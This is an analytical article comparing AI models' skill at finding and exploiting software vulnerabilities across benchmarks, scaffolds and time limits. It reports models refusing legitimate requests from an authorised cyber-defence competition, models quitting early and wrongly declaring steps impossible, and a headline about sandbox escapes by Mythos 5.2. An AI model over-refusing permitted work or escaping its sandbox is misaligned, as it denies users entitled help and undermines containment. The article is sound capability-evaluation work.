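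The fourfold increase may understate Mythos Preview's progress. The model could use only crashes that Opus 4.6 had found, and perhaps few of those bugs were exploitable at all. The 12-fold increase in discovery is also uncertain, because the two searches may not have used the same amount of time or money.

The test ran Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's process sandbox, which limits what an attacker can do after taking over part of the browser, and without Firefox's other layers of defence. Ben Asher and colleagues point out that these defences would have stopped Opus 4.6's exploits in the real browser. Both models were tested without them, so their absence doesn't explain the difference between the two results. Because they were missing, 72.4% is not an estimate of how often Mythos Preview could have attacked a Firefox user.

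Anthropic repeated the test without the two bugs that Mythos Preview used most. Mythos Preview still did best, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model, unexpectedly did better than before. After reading a few of its attempts, Anthropic suggested that Sonnet 4.6 had also recognized the two bugs as the most promising but couldn't exploit them. With those bugs gone, it explored others and made more progress. If this explanation is right, Sonnet 4.6 could judge which bugs were exploitable about as well as Mythos Preview, but lacked the skill to exploit them.

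### A thousand open-source projects

The Firefox exploitation test gives the model the crashes, so it can't measure improvement at finding bugs. Another Anthropic test measures bug finding and exploitation in the same run. Carlini and colleagues describe a version that covers about 1,000 open-source projects and 7,000 entry points, the places where a program accepts outside data. Each model gets one run per entry point, and the test grades its worst crash on a five-level scale, from a basic crash to full control over what the program does next.

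Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused 150 to 175 crashes at the first level and about 100 at the second. Each reached the third level once and none higher. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the first two levels and a handful at the third and fourth, and took full control of ten programs.

Mythos Preview was better than the older models at finding and triggering bugs as well as at exploiting them. It caused two to four times as many crashes as each older model. Carlini and colleagues don't make clear whether the first-level figure includes the second-level crashes, so the total for each older model is between 150 and 275.

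More crashes also mean more chances to write an exploit, which could explain some of the ten full takeovers. Mythos Preview took control in about 1.6% of its crashes. The two older models had 300 to 550 crashes between them, so at the same rate they would have taken control of five to nine programs. They took control of none, and the probability of that at the same rate is less than 1%. This calculation is rough because the two models probably hit many of the same bugs, but it suggests that Mythos Preview was better at exploiting the bugs it found, as well as finding more of them.

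### Epoch AI's analysis

In June 2026, Epoch AI examined the public evidence on how well models find vulnerabilities and write exploits. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure exploit writing, into one score for each model. Scores had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

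Besides exploitation tests, the index includes hacking contests and simulated networks, which test both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and one test of defensive skills. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from four tests. Two of them, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, supply the bug and so measure mainly exploitation. The other two, the AI Security Institute's ranges and Anthropic's SCONE-Bench, which uses 405 smart contracts, require the model to find a way in as well. The index also gives each model a single score, which can't show whether one skill has improved more than the other. The results on ExploitGym, ExploitBench and Firefox are therefore better evidence of a jump in exploitation than the index is.

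Epoch AI found no public test of vulnerability discovery that could still show progress, so it counted the vulnerabilities recorded in the software of 21 notable organisations. The number rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and 262% above it in May. These figures will probably rise because vulnerabilities take time to enter the records.

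This increase could be due to higher spending instead of a better model:

bugs found = money spent × bugs found per dollar

The April figure is 2.42 times the baseline. A model that found twice as many bugs per dollar could produce most of that increase, but so could an older model with 2.42 times the budget. Spending probably rose sharply. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits through Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI had its own programme, Daybreak.

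The organisations' own reports don't settle the question. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw. Amazon's cloud division said it was better than earlier models. Palo Alto Networks said that AI models had done a year's worth of security testing in less than three weeks, but those included OpenAI's models. Epoch AI cautions that these organisations received free credits from Anthropic and so aren't neutral.

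Anthropic's open-source test partly addresses the spending objection, because each model had the same number of runs and Mythos Preview still caused at least twice as many crashes. But each run may have cost more with Mythos Preview, so the test doesn't show that it found more bugs per dollar. Someone could test that by giving both models the same budget to search the same old version of a program. Carlini and colleagues report that a thousand runs on the OpenBSD operating system cost less than $20,000, so a large company could afford the experiment.

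### What happened with curl

Epoch AI's main example of a modest gain is curl, the file-transfer tool. Curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one low-severity bug and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that the model found more or better issues than earlier tools.

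Epoch AI concludes that earlier AI tools seem to have found all the bugs in curl that Mythos Preview would otherwise have found. This is plausible, but curl is a poor test of how much a new model has improved, because even a much better model will find almost nothing if only a few bugs are left. A fairer test would give both generations a copy of curl from before the bugs found by AI scanners were fixed.

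Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploitation, but that nobody knows how much better it was at discovery on a fixed budget. It thinks discovery improved mostly through fewer false alarms and better judgments of how serious each bug was. Carlini and colleagues report that human experts gave exactly the same severity rating as Mythos Preview in 89% of 198 reports, and were within one level of it in 98%. The same figures for Opus 4.6 would show whether this was an improvement.

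### How exploits help a model discard false finds

Better exploit writing may explain why there were fewer false alarms, because a model that tries and fails to exploit a suspected bug can withdraw its report. A new model that had improved only at writing exploits could therefore score higher on both exploitation and detection, even if it understood source code no better than its predecessor.

How much being able to write exploits helps probably depends on the kind of bug. For memory errors, researchers already have tools that detect when a program touches memory it shouldn't. According to Carlini and colleagues, with these tools all 112 of Opus 4.6's Firefox reports described real bugs, even though only 22 counted as vulnerabilities and the model could exploit almost none of them. Writing exploits should help more with flaws that don't cause a crash, such as a login page that accepts an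 empty password.

A failed exploit doesn't prove that a bug is harmless. If Opus 4.6 had left out every Firefox bug it couldn't exploit, it would have reported one bug instead of 112. To measure detection alone, researchers should record suspected bugs before the model tries to write an exploit.

### Claude models since Mythos Preview

Anthropic later narrowed its open-source test to about 830 entry points in 228 projects, all with inputs known to have caused crashes. Models find bugs far more often on this version, so its scores can't be compared with those from the original 7,000 entry points. The table combines results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September. The Mythos Preview figures come from Epoch AI and the earlier system card. A model is counted as finding a bug if it caused a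 crash, and a full takeover means it gained control over what the program did next.

| Model | Found a bug | Full takeovers | Firefox exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.5% or 61.5% | 0 | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 76.7% | not given | 72.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 | 88.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 | 98.0% |

The Opus 5 system card gives 38.5% for Opus 4.8, while Epoch AI gives 61.5%, citing the Mythos 5 system card. These figures add up to 100%, so one of them is probably the share of entry points where the model found nothing.

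Comparing models within the same line makes sense because Opus models are cheaper and generally weaker than Mythos models. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the share of entry points where the model found a bug rose by 18 or 41 percentage points, depending on which figure is right, and the share of successful attempts to exploit Firefox rose by 44 points. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic deliberately withheld cyber-focused training from both models. The gains therefore support the idea that general improvements raise skill at both bug finding and exploit writing.

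In the Mythos line, by contrast, the bug-finding score hardly changed over three models, while exploitation kept improving. The difference between bug-finding scores of 80.0% and 78.7% could easily be due to chance, because with 830 entry points, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The increase from 13 to 17 takeovers could also be due to chance, but on ExploitBench the number of attempts that reached code execution rose from 132 to 222 out of 410.

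The improvement on Firefox is less certain. Mozilla had fixed the bugs by early March 2026, and Mythos 5.1's training data runs to June, so the data may include the fixes or Anthropic's description of one of the exploits. A score of 98.0% also leaves almost no room for future models to improve.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 find bugs about equally often, but Mythos 5 took control of 13 programs and Opus 5 took control of 4. If the two models were equally good at writing exploits, a difference this large would occur about one time in 20. Mythos 5 also did better on Firefox, where it scored 88.4% and Opus 5 scored 52.4%. Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at identifying vulnerabilities but weaker at developing exploits. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Anthropic says it produced this gap deliberately by not training Opus 5 directly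 on offensive tasks.

The Firefox test gives every model the crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found, so it can't show how well they find vulnerabilities. The system card also cites its results as evidence that Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are about equally good at finding them. Opus 5 made at least partial progress in 87.2% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 90.0%, but partial progress means controlling part of a known crash.

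### Is 80% the maximum?

Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 may all score close to 80% because that is near the highest achievable score. The projects in the test are fully patched, and some entry points may have no findable bugs left. If so, Mythos 5.1 could be better at discovery than Mythos 5 without scoring higher.

Anthropic could check this by comparing the entry points where each model found nothing. Each of the three models failed on about 20% of them. If their failures were unrelated, all three would fail on the same entry point only about 0.9% of the time:

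0.200 × 0.206 × 0.213 ≈ 0.009

That is about 7 of the 830 entry points. If the models all failed on the same 160 or so, the test would probably be at its ceiling. A number in between would be harder to interpret, because some bugs are hard for every model but not impossible to find.

The results show that models with the same bug-finding score can differ greatly in how well they write exploits, even if the bug-finding test was too easy to separate them. In that case, equal scores would not show that the models are equally good at finding harder bugs than those in the test.

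Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company found the model better at discovering vulnerabilities. A score well above 80% on the open-source test would be evidence that the earlier models had not reached a ceiling.

### GPT and Gemini

OpenAI's models also seem to be improving at both skills. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at both finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. Its perfect score on ExploitBench measures only exploitation. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that, in an internal test built from recently disclosed vulnerabilities, the model found two previously unknown ones and used them in an attack. Irregular also saw GPT-6 Astra find and exploit unknown flaws in real systems.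 These attacks required both skills, so they don't show which improved more.

VPN Central's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster* reports OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for defenders. The model scored 69.8% on SEC-bench Pro, where models have to locate and trigger a bug, up from 63.1% for GPT-5.5. On ExploitGym, it scored 39.5%, up from 25.95%.

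A gain in percentage points can mean different things at different places on the scale, so we compare the odds, the number of successes per failure. The odds of success rose by 35% on SEC-bench Pro and by 86% on ExploitGym. Both skills improved, and exploitation apparently improved more. However, if OpenAI used all 344 bugs in SEC-bench Pro, the gain on that test is less than two standard errors and could be partly luck.

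Epoch AI lists a score of 0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on CyScenarioBench, another test of whole attacks. The smart-contract studies are more useful for this comparison because CyberChainBench and Peng and colleagues' rerun of EVMbench both include successive models. The table shows how many percentage points each score changed from one model to the next. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, it uses the average score across four reasoning settings.

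| Step | Test | Change in detection | Change in exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro | EVMbench | +18.3 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | EVMbench | +16.7 | +22.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | EVMbench | +2.5 | +31.9 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3-Codex | EVMbench | −2.5 | +17.9 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | CyberChainBench | +14.8 | +25.8 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | CyberChainBench | +5.0 | +0.4 |
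| Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | CyberChainBench | +2.9 | +4.9 |

Both scores rose in five of the seven steps, but a large gain in one skill did not reliably come with a large gain in the other. The rank correlation between the gains is −0.36, which could easily be due to chance with only seven steps.

In two of the steps from one generation to the next, one ability seems to have improved without the other. Gemini's detection score doubled, a gain of more than three standard errors, while the fall in its exploitation score could be chance. Sonnet's exploitation score also doubled, a gain of more than two standard errors, while its detection score hardly changed. Because the EVMbench exploitation scores come from only 24 flaws, confidence in either result would require repeating these comparisons on more flaws.

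### Why attack records don't measure the models' skill

Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports that the security firm VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 vulnerabilities it counted that people had discovered with the help of AI. That is about the same as the rate for all vulnerabilities.

This figure doesn't show how well models write exploits. The model that found a bug is usually not the one used to attack it, and the attacker may not be using AI at all. Criminals also choose bugs in widely used software that people are slow to update, and may ignore an easily exploited bug that brings in no money. If defenders find a bug first and fix it quickly, nobody may ever attack it, even if a model could write an exploit in an hour. Measuring skill requires knowing how many exploits a model attempted and how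 many worked, but attack records contain only successful attacks that someone noticed.

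## Allowing for scaffolds, prior exposure and refusals

Unlike attack records, tests include failed attempts, but a failure doesn't always show that the model lacked the skill. The scaffold may have lacked a tool, time may have run out, or the model may have refused the task or given up too early. A success can also be misleading if the model remembered the answer from its training data.

Scaffolds, prior exposure and refusals can create an apparent link between detection and exploitation, or hide a real one. Suppose two models, Ash and Birch, can each detect 60% of the bugs in a test and exploit 30%. If only Ash runs in a scaffold that helps with both tasks, it might score 70% and 40%. Ash would then look better at both tasks, but only because of its scaffold. If Ash instead declines half of the exploitation tasks, it scores 60% and 15%, which makes the two skills look separate even though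 the models are equally good at both. Prior exposure can have either effect. A model trained on both the bug reports and the published exploits may do better on both tests, while one trained only on the reports may improve only at detection.

### Running the same model in different scaffolds

EVMbench tested nearly every model in the scaffold built by that model's developer, so a high score could be due to the model or the scaffold. In March 2026, Peng and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. Their re-evaluation tested 26 agents on detection, and 15 of those on exploitation as well, using three scaffolds: Claude Code, Codex and the open-source OpenCode. They ran three models in both OpenCode and the model developer's scaffold, and ran one of those models at four reasoning settings.

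| Model | Detection, developer's scaffold | Detection, OpenCode | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.8% | 35.8% | +5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 29.2% | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, low | 27.5% | 29.2% | +1.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, medium | 21.7% | 24.2% | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, high | 22.5% | 27.5% | +5.0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, xhigh | 25.0% | 23.3% | −1.7 |

OpenCode did better in five of the six comparisons, by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points. Differences this small can move an agent several places in the ranking, because many of the 26 scores are close together. They could also be due to chance. Five points is only 6 of the 120 flaws, and most agents ran once. If the scaffold made no difference, OpenCode would still do better in at least five of six comparisons about 11% of the time.

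This comparison covers only detection, so it can't show whether a scaffold helps one skill more than the other. On the exploitation tasks, Claude models always ran in Claude Code, GPT models in Codex and Gemini models in OpenCode. Gemini 3.1 Pro came fourth of 26 on detection but tenth of 15 on exploitation. The scaffold alone can't explain this difference, because Gemini 3 Pro also ran in OpenCode and showed the opposite pattern.

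Individual tools may have more uneven effects. When Peng and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a set of custom tools, its detection score rose by 2.5 percentage points and its exploitation score fell by about 11. However, the exploitation test was so small that the fall could easily be due to chance.

The service that supplies a model is another possible source of error. GPT-5.3-Codex's best exploitation score in the re-evaluation was 49.7%, compared with 72.2% in the original study of the same tasks. The gap is about one and a half standard errors, so it may be partly due to chance. But Peng and colleagues accessed all the models through OpenRouter, an intermediary. They cite research that found some other third-party services supplied a different model from the one advertised, and they can't rule this out for their own tests.

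CVE-Bench, which has 40 critical flaws in web applications, allows a more direct comparison of the two skills. In one setting, agents are told about the flaw and mainly have to exploit it, while in the other they have to find it first. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model GLM-5.2 in a plain scaffold, in OpenCode and in the paper's own scaffold, which coordinates several agents.

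| Scaffold | Find and exploit the flaw | Exploit a described flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50.0% | 85.0% |
| OpenCode | 65.0% | 87.5% |
| DoGNAVY-Exploit | 97.5% | 100.0% |

Compared with the plain scaffold, DoGNAVY-Exploit added 47.5 points when the model had to find the flaw and 15 points when the flaw was described to it. It is impossible to tell from these gains whether the scaffold helps more with finding flaws or with exploiting them, because the plain scaffold failed on only 6 of the 40 described flaws, so 15 points was the largest gain possible. DoGNAVY-Exploit eliminated 19 of 20 failures in the first setting and all 6 in the second.

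Scaffolds can make a larger difference on harder exploitation tests. In Claude Code, GLM-5.2 exploited 39 of the 869 bugs in the current version of ExploitGym. In DoGNAVY-Exploit, it exploited 79 of a subset of 225, more than the 61 that GPT-5.4 exploited in Codex on the full set. The conditions weren't equal, because the DoGNAVY-Exploit team's security experts chose the subset and the team's runs could last eight hours instead of six. DoGNAVY-Exploit also gives the model expert knowledge about exploitation. Without that knowledge, the stronger GLM-5.3 exploited 24 bugs instead of 30 in a sample of 40, so part of the score reflects the skill of the people who wrote the scaffold.

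A scaffold can limit detection as well. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026) identifies a case in which the scaffold, before the model runs, caps the share of flaws an agent can find. If a scaffold passed on only 300 of Jamlabel's 400 files, no model could find a flaw in the other 100. A better model might then improve at exploitation while its detection score stayed at the cap, which would look like a dissociation. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites research showing that scaffolds can affect scores more than models do and can reverse the models' ranking. It recommends that every benchmark report name both the scaffold and the model.

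### Bugs the models can't have read about

All 120 flaws in EVMbench come from audits with public reports, and about 36 of the 40 audits predate August 2025. Models released since then may have been trained on those reports. Peng and colleagues have no direct evidence that this affected the scores. To test for it, they collected 22 attacks on live smart contracts from after mid-February 2026, too late to be in any of the models' training data. Each attack used a single flaw and caused a confirmed loss. Eight of the 26 agents tried to detect these flaws.

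| Agent | EVMbench | Rank | New incidents | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.5% | 1 | 65.0% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, custom tools | 37.5% | 2 | 30.0% | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.2% | 3 | 55.0% | 3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, low | 27.5% | 4 | 54.5% | 4 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, xhigh | 25.0% | 5 | 50.0% | 5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, high | 22.5% | 6 | 59.1% | 2 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, medium | 21.7% | 7 | 45.5% | 6 |
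| GLM-5 | 20.8% | 8 | 42.9% | 7 |

Seven of the eight agents scored higher on the new incidents, but memory may still have played a role in EVMbench. The new incidents may be easier to detect because each involves one serious flaw that an attacker had already exploited.

GLM-5 was second from last on both sets, ranking 25th of 26 agents on EVMbench and 7th of 8 on the new incidents. Peng and colleagues treat this as a rise from 25th to 7th, and it is one of their examples in concluding that the rankings are unstable. The rank correlation between the two sets is 0.36 for all eight agents and 0.79 without Gemini. Gemini fell from second place to last, as one would expect if it had remembered some of the audit reports. The fall could also reflect a weakness with this type of contract, or bad luck, since its score on the new incidents is based on only 20 cases.

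### Zero exploits in 110 attempts

Five agents then tried to exploit the flaws behind the 22 new incidents. Each had a copy of the blockchain from just before the attack and six hours to make a profit. All 110 attempts failed, even though the best agent had detected 65% of the flaws. The agents typically spent most of their time reading source code and looking up the state of the blockchain. They commonly failed because they didn't understand how the target depended on other contracts, gave up after several failed transactions, or couldn't put all the steps of an attack together.

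Peng and colleagues argue that this contradicts EVMbench's conclusion that discovery is the main obstacle. Their detection scores support the argument to some extent. If the five agents found flaws as often in the exploitation runs as in the detection runs, they would have found the right flaw in about 55 of the 110 attempts. If they could then exploit one in ten of the flaws they found, the probability of no successes at all would be

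0.9^55 ≈ 0.003

or 0.3%. The true probability is somewhat higher because the agents all worked on the same 22 incidents, so their failures aren't independent.

However, the incident tasks were stricter than EVMbench's exploitation tasks. The agents had to work with live financial systems connected to many other contracts, obtain the tokens they needed and end up with a net profit, with no partial credit. The experiment combined a harder setting, all-or-nothing scoring and a lack of prior exposure, so any of these could explain the drop to zero. These agents could often detect flaws that they couldn't exploit under realistic conditions, but because all five tied at zero, the results can't show whether better detectors are also better exploiters.

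A later test shows that language models can exploit new flaws in smart contracts. Cheng and colleagues tested Claude models on 12 attacks reported after 1 January 2026, the latest knowledge cutoff of any model in the test. The models had to find each flaw as well as exploit it. Mythos Preview exploited all 12, and older models exploited some of them. Each model had eight tries per contract, which would turn a 5% chance of success per try into a 34% chance of at least one success. Mythos Preview was also much stronger than the models that Peng and colleagues had tested two months earlier. The zero result therefore describes five agents with one try each in early 2026, not a general limit on what language models can do with unfamiliar bugs.

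### ExploitGym's results

ExploitGym (May 2026) avoids part of this problem by giving agents the bug. Of its 898 bugs, 520 are in ordinary programs, such as the video tool FFmpeg, 185 are in V8 and 193 are in the Linux kernel. Wang and colleagues gave agents the source code, the compiled program, a description of the bug and an input that triggers it, but not the fix. To succeed, an agent had to run unauthorised code, use it to retrieve a secret flag, and convince an AI judge that it had exploited the intended bug. Each agent had one attempt per bug, with a two-hour limit and the mitigations switched off.

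| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total successes | Flags captured | Average minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 226 | 102 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 210 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 65 | 104 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 36 | 67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 18 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 9 | 14 |
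| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 118 |

The models' ranking depends on the target. Mythos Preview exploited the most bugs in ordinary programs and V8, but GPT-5.5 exploited nearly twice as many kernel bugs as Mythos Preview. A researcher who paired a detection test on web applications with the kernel part of ExploitGym could mistake a difference between types of software for a gap between detection and exploitation. Many of ExploitGym's bugs in ordinary programs come from CyberGym, so researchers could compare triggering and exploitation on the same bugs.

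Success also depends heavily on how hard a bug is to exploit. The two best models that Wang and colleagues report on, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both exploited the same 91 bugs. Wang and colleagues emphasise the differences between the models, with 56 bugs that only Mythos Preview exploited and 26 that only GPT-5.5 exploited. If the models' successes were unrelated, however, the expected overlap would be only about 21 bugs. A bug that one strong model can exploit is therefore much more likely than average to be exploitable by the other, and a detection score from a different set of bugs would not reflect this.

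The agents didn't all work under the same conditions. Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, although Cheng and colleagues describe the prompts as identical for all models. The GPT and Gemini models ran in their developers' scaffolds, while GLM-5.1 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. These differences probably don't explain gaps as large as 157 to 15, but they make small gaps hard to interpret.

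Mitigations affected the models unequally. In the repeat runs with mitigations on, Mythos Preview kept 17 of its 38 exploits for V8, but only 25 of 107 for ordinary programs and 3 of 12 for the kernel. GPT-5.5 kept a smaller share than Mythos Preview for V8 (3 of 27) and ordinary programs (10 of 71), but a larger share for the kernel (8 of 22). In total, Mythos Preview had 1.3 times as many successes as GPT-5.5 without mitigations and 2.1 times as many with them.

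A later generation of models, GPT-5.6, also struggled with well-defended targets. According to OpenAI's safety report, *GPT-5.6*, the models could find vulnerabilities and build parts of exploits, but couldn't carry out complete attacks on such targets without human help.

### Models that decline the task

GPT-5.4 refused to develop an exploit for safety reasons 36 times, and GLM-5.1 did so 23 times. These refusals had little effect on the results. If GPT-5.4 had succeeded on the 36 refused tasks as often as on the rest, it would have exploited about two more bugs. Wang and colleagues ran the main tests under access programmes for approved researchers, because OpenAI's default safety filters stopped GPT-5.5 from making any progress towards an exploit.

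In other tests, refusals affect the results much more. GPT-5.3-Codex declined both of Forescout's exploitation tasks but passed both recognition tasks, so a table of scores that counted refusals as failures would show a complete dissociation. If a model refuses a share r of the exploitation tasks and succeeds at a rate e on the ones it attempts, its recorded score is

(1 − r) × e

Dividing the recorded score by 1 − r gives e, the success rate on attempted tasks. This estimates the model's skill on the whole test only if the refused tasks are about as hard as the others. If a model mostly refuses the hardest tasks, the estimate is too high.

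The wording of a task can make a model more likely to refuse it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber defence competition, where all the requests were legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of them, with rates for three models ranging from 6.6% to 19.5%. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words like "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of requests that had the same meaning but didn't use such words. Exploitation tests naturally contain more of these words than detection tests, so a cautious model can have a large level gap for reasons unrelated to its skill.

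It can be hard to tell whether a model scores higher because it refuses less often or because it is more skilled. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for security professionals, to refuse less often. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*, it completed 95% of a set of high-risk requests, while the version of GPT-5.6 Sol for approved defenders completed 2%. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber also beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym. But OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that it scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding vulnerabilities, proving that they are real and reporting them.

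Neither the rise in the exploitation score nor the fall in the detection score necessarily reflects a difference in skill. Fewer refusals could have raised the exploitation score, and OpenAI attributes the lower detection score to shorter, less detailed reports. Counting how many ExploitGym tasks GPT-5.6 Sol refused would help test the first explanation, and grading only whether each model found the right flaw would help test the second.

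Refusals are a less likely explanation for the progress from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5-Cyber. Wang and colleagues mention refusals on ExploitGym only for GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1, so GPT-5.5 probably refused few tasks. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that the score on CyberGym, the triggering test, rose by only 3.8 percentage points, much less than the score on ExploitGym. The smaller gain may be due to CyberGym's ceiling effect.

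### Models that give up

Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 7 bugs in ExploitGym, fewer than half as many as Opus 4.6, the model it replaced. Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often judged a bug unexploitable and stopped early. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes and $3.40 on each task, compared with 67 minutes and $21.76 for Opus 4.6. On CyberChainBench, Opus 4.7 scored higher on exploitation than Opus 4.6, which also suggests that its low score on ExploitGym was mostly due to giving up rather than a lack of skill.

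Stopping early isn't always a mistake, because many bugs can't be exploited. Having agents continue is the way to find out whether they stopped too soon. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) tested this on ExploitBench with two open models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro. In one arm, a run ended when the model stopped working. In the other, the scaffold prompted the model to carry on and periodically replaced its history with a summary. Both arms had a limit of 2,000 turns.

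When allowed to stop before the limit, the models did so in more than 90% of runs. Continuing raised the average number of ExploitBench's 16 steps completed from 3.1 to 4.9 for DeepSeek and from 3.0 to 5.4 for MiMo. For DeepSeek, continuing added an average of 2.4 steps on bugs for which Mythos Preview had achieved code execution and 1.2 on the others, so early stopping hid more of its skill on bugs known to be exploitable.

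The benefit of continuing soon declined. DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 steps between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. By then, 42% of its turns were further attempts to stop. Its summaries often described a step as impossible, which may have made it less likely to try again. DeepSeek completed 11% of the steps it had declared impossible later in the run, and MiMo completed 14%.

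Kang and colleagues then changed the scaffold to restart the model from a summary whenever it stopped repeatedly, and to list its claims of impossibility as unproven. On the 21 bugs where Mythos Preview had achieved code execution, MiMo completed 67.0% of the steps in at least one of three runs. When it could stop by itself, it completed 32.4%. GPT-5.5 had completed 58.6% of the steps on the same bugs, with ExploitBench's coaching and a limit of 300 turns. MiMo's rank relative to GPT-5.5 therefore depends on how long MiMo has to work and what happens when it stops. MiMo had almost seven times as many turns, so its higher score doesn't show that it is better at writing exploits.

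Agents also stop early on detection tests, so if a researcher prompts them to continue only on the exploitation test, the two scores will reflect different levels of persistence.

### How much time a test allows

Time limits affect strong and weak models differently. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. Wang and colleagues reran Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview with a six-hour limit. Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes within 30 minutes and made almost no progress after that. Mythos Preview was still exploiting more bugs well after two hours, and its total hadn't levelled off by the end.

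A short limit therefore understates the gap between these two models. If the limit affected detection less, because finding a flaw usually takes less time than exploiting it, the strongest models would appear to have improved more at detection than at exploitation. That difference might disappear with a long enough limit.

More time may not help every strong model this much. In results that Wang, Guo and colleagues collected, GPT-5.5 exploited 129 of 869 bugs with six hours per task, only slightly more than the 120 of 898 it exploited with two hours. Long tests are also expensive. The same researchers estimate that running GPT-5.6 Sol on all 869 bugs with a six-hour limit would cost about $127,700. A cheaper option is to test every bug with a short limit and a random sample with a longer one, to see which models exploit more bugs when given more time.

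### When an agent exploits a different flaw

Mythos Preview captured 226 flags on ExploitGym but exploited the intended bug in 157 cases. In the other 69, it ran unauthorised code by another route. Wang and colleagues read some of the transcripts and found that agents usually came across a nearby flaw that was easier to use. Less often, they decided that the intended bug couldn't be exploited and searched the program for a new one. The flag count can therefore reflect a model's ability to find bugs as well as its ability to exploit the ones it is given.

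Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 captured almost the same number of flags, but Mythos Preview exploited many more of the intended bugs. Both counts are imperfect measures of exploitation. The flag count includes flags that agents captured through an easier flaw than the intended one, while the intended-bug count leaves out cases where an agent took the easier route but could have exploited the intended bug with more effort.

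Subtracting successes from flags gives a rough measure of how often each agent found and exploited another flaw. The difference ranges from 2 for Opus 4.7 to 90 for GPT-5.5. Across the seven models, its rank correlation with the number of intended bugs exploited is 0.82. Both counts require a working exploit, and early stopping lowers both, so the correlation doesn't establish that the best exploiters are also the best at discovery. Agents may also have remembered flaws in old versions of the software from their training data. To measure discovery separately, a tester would have to record every other flaw the agents found, including those they couldn't exploit.

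The type of software affects how often this happens. When Wang, Guo and colleagues ran two GLM models on parts of ExploitGym, the models captured 71 flags through other flaws, 70 in ordinary programs and one in V8 or the kernel. Results on V8 and kernel bugs are therefore a cleaner measure of exploitation.

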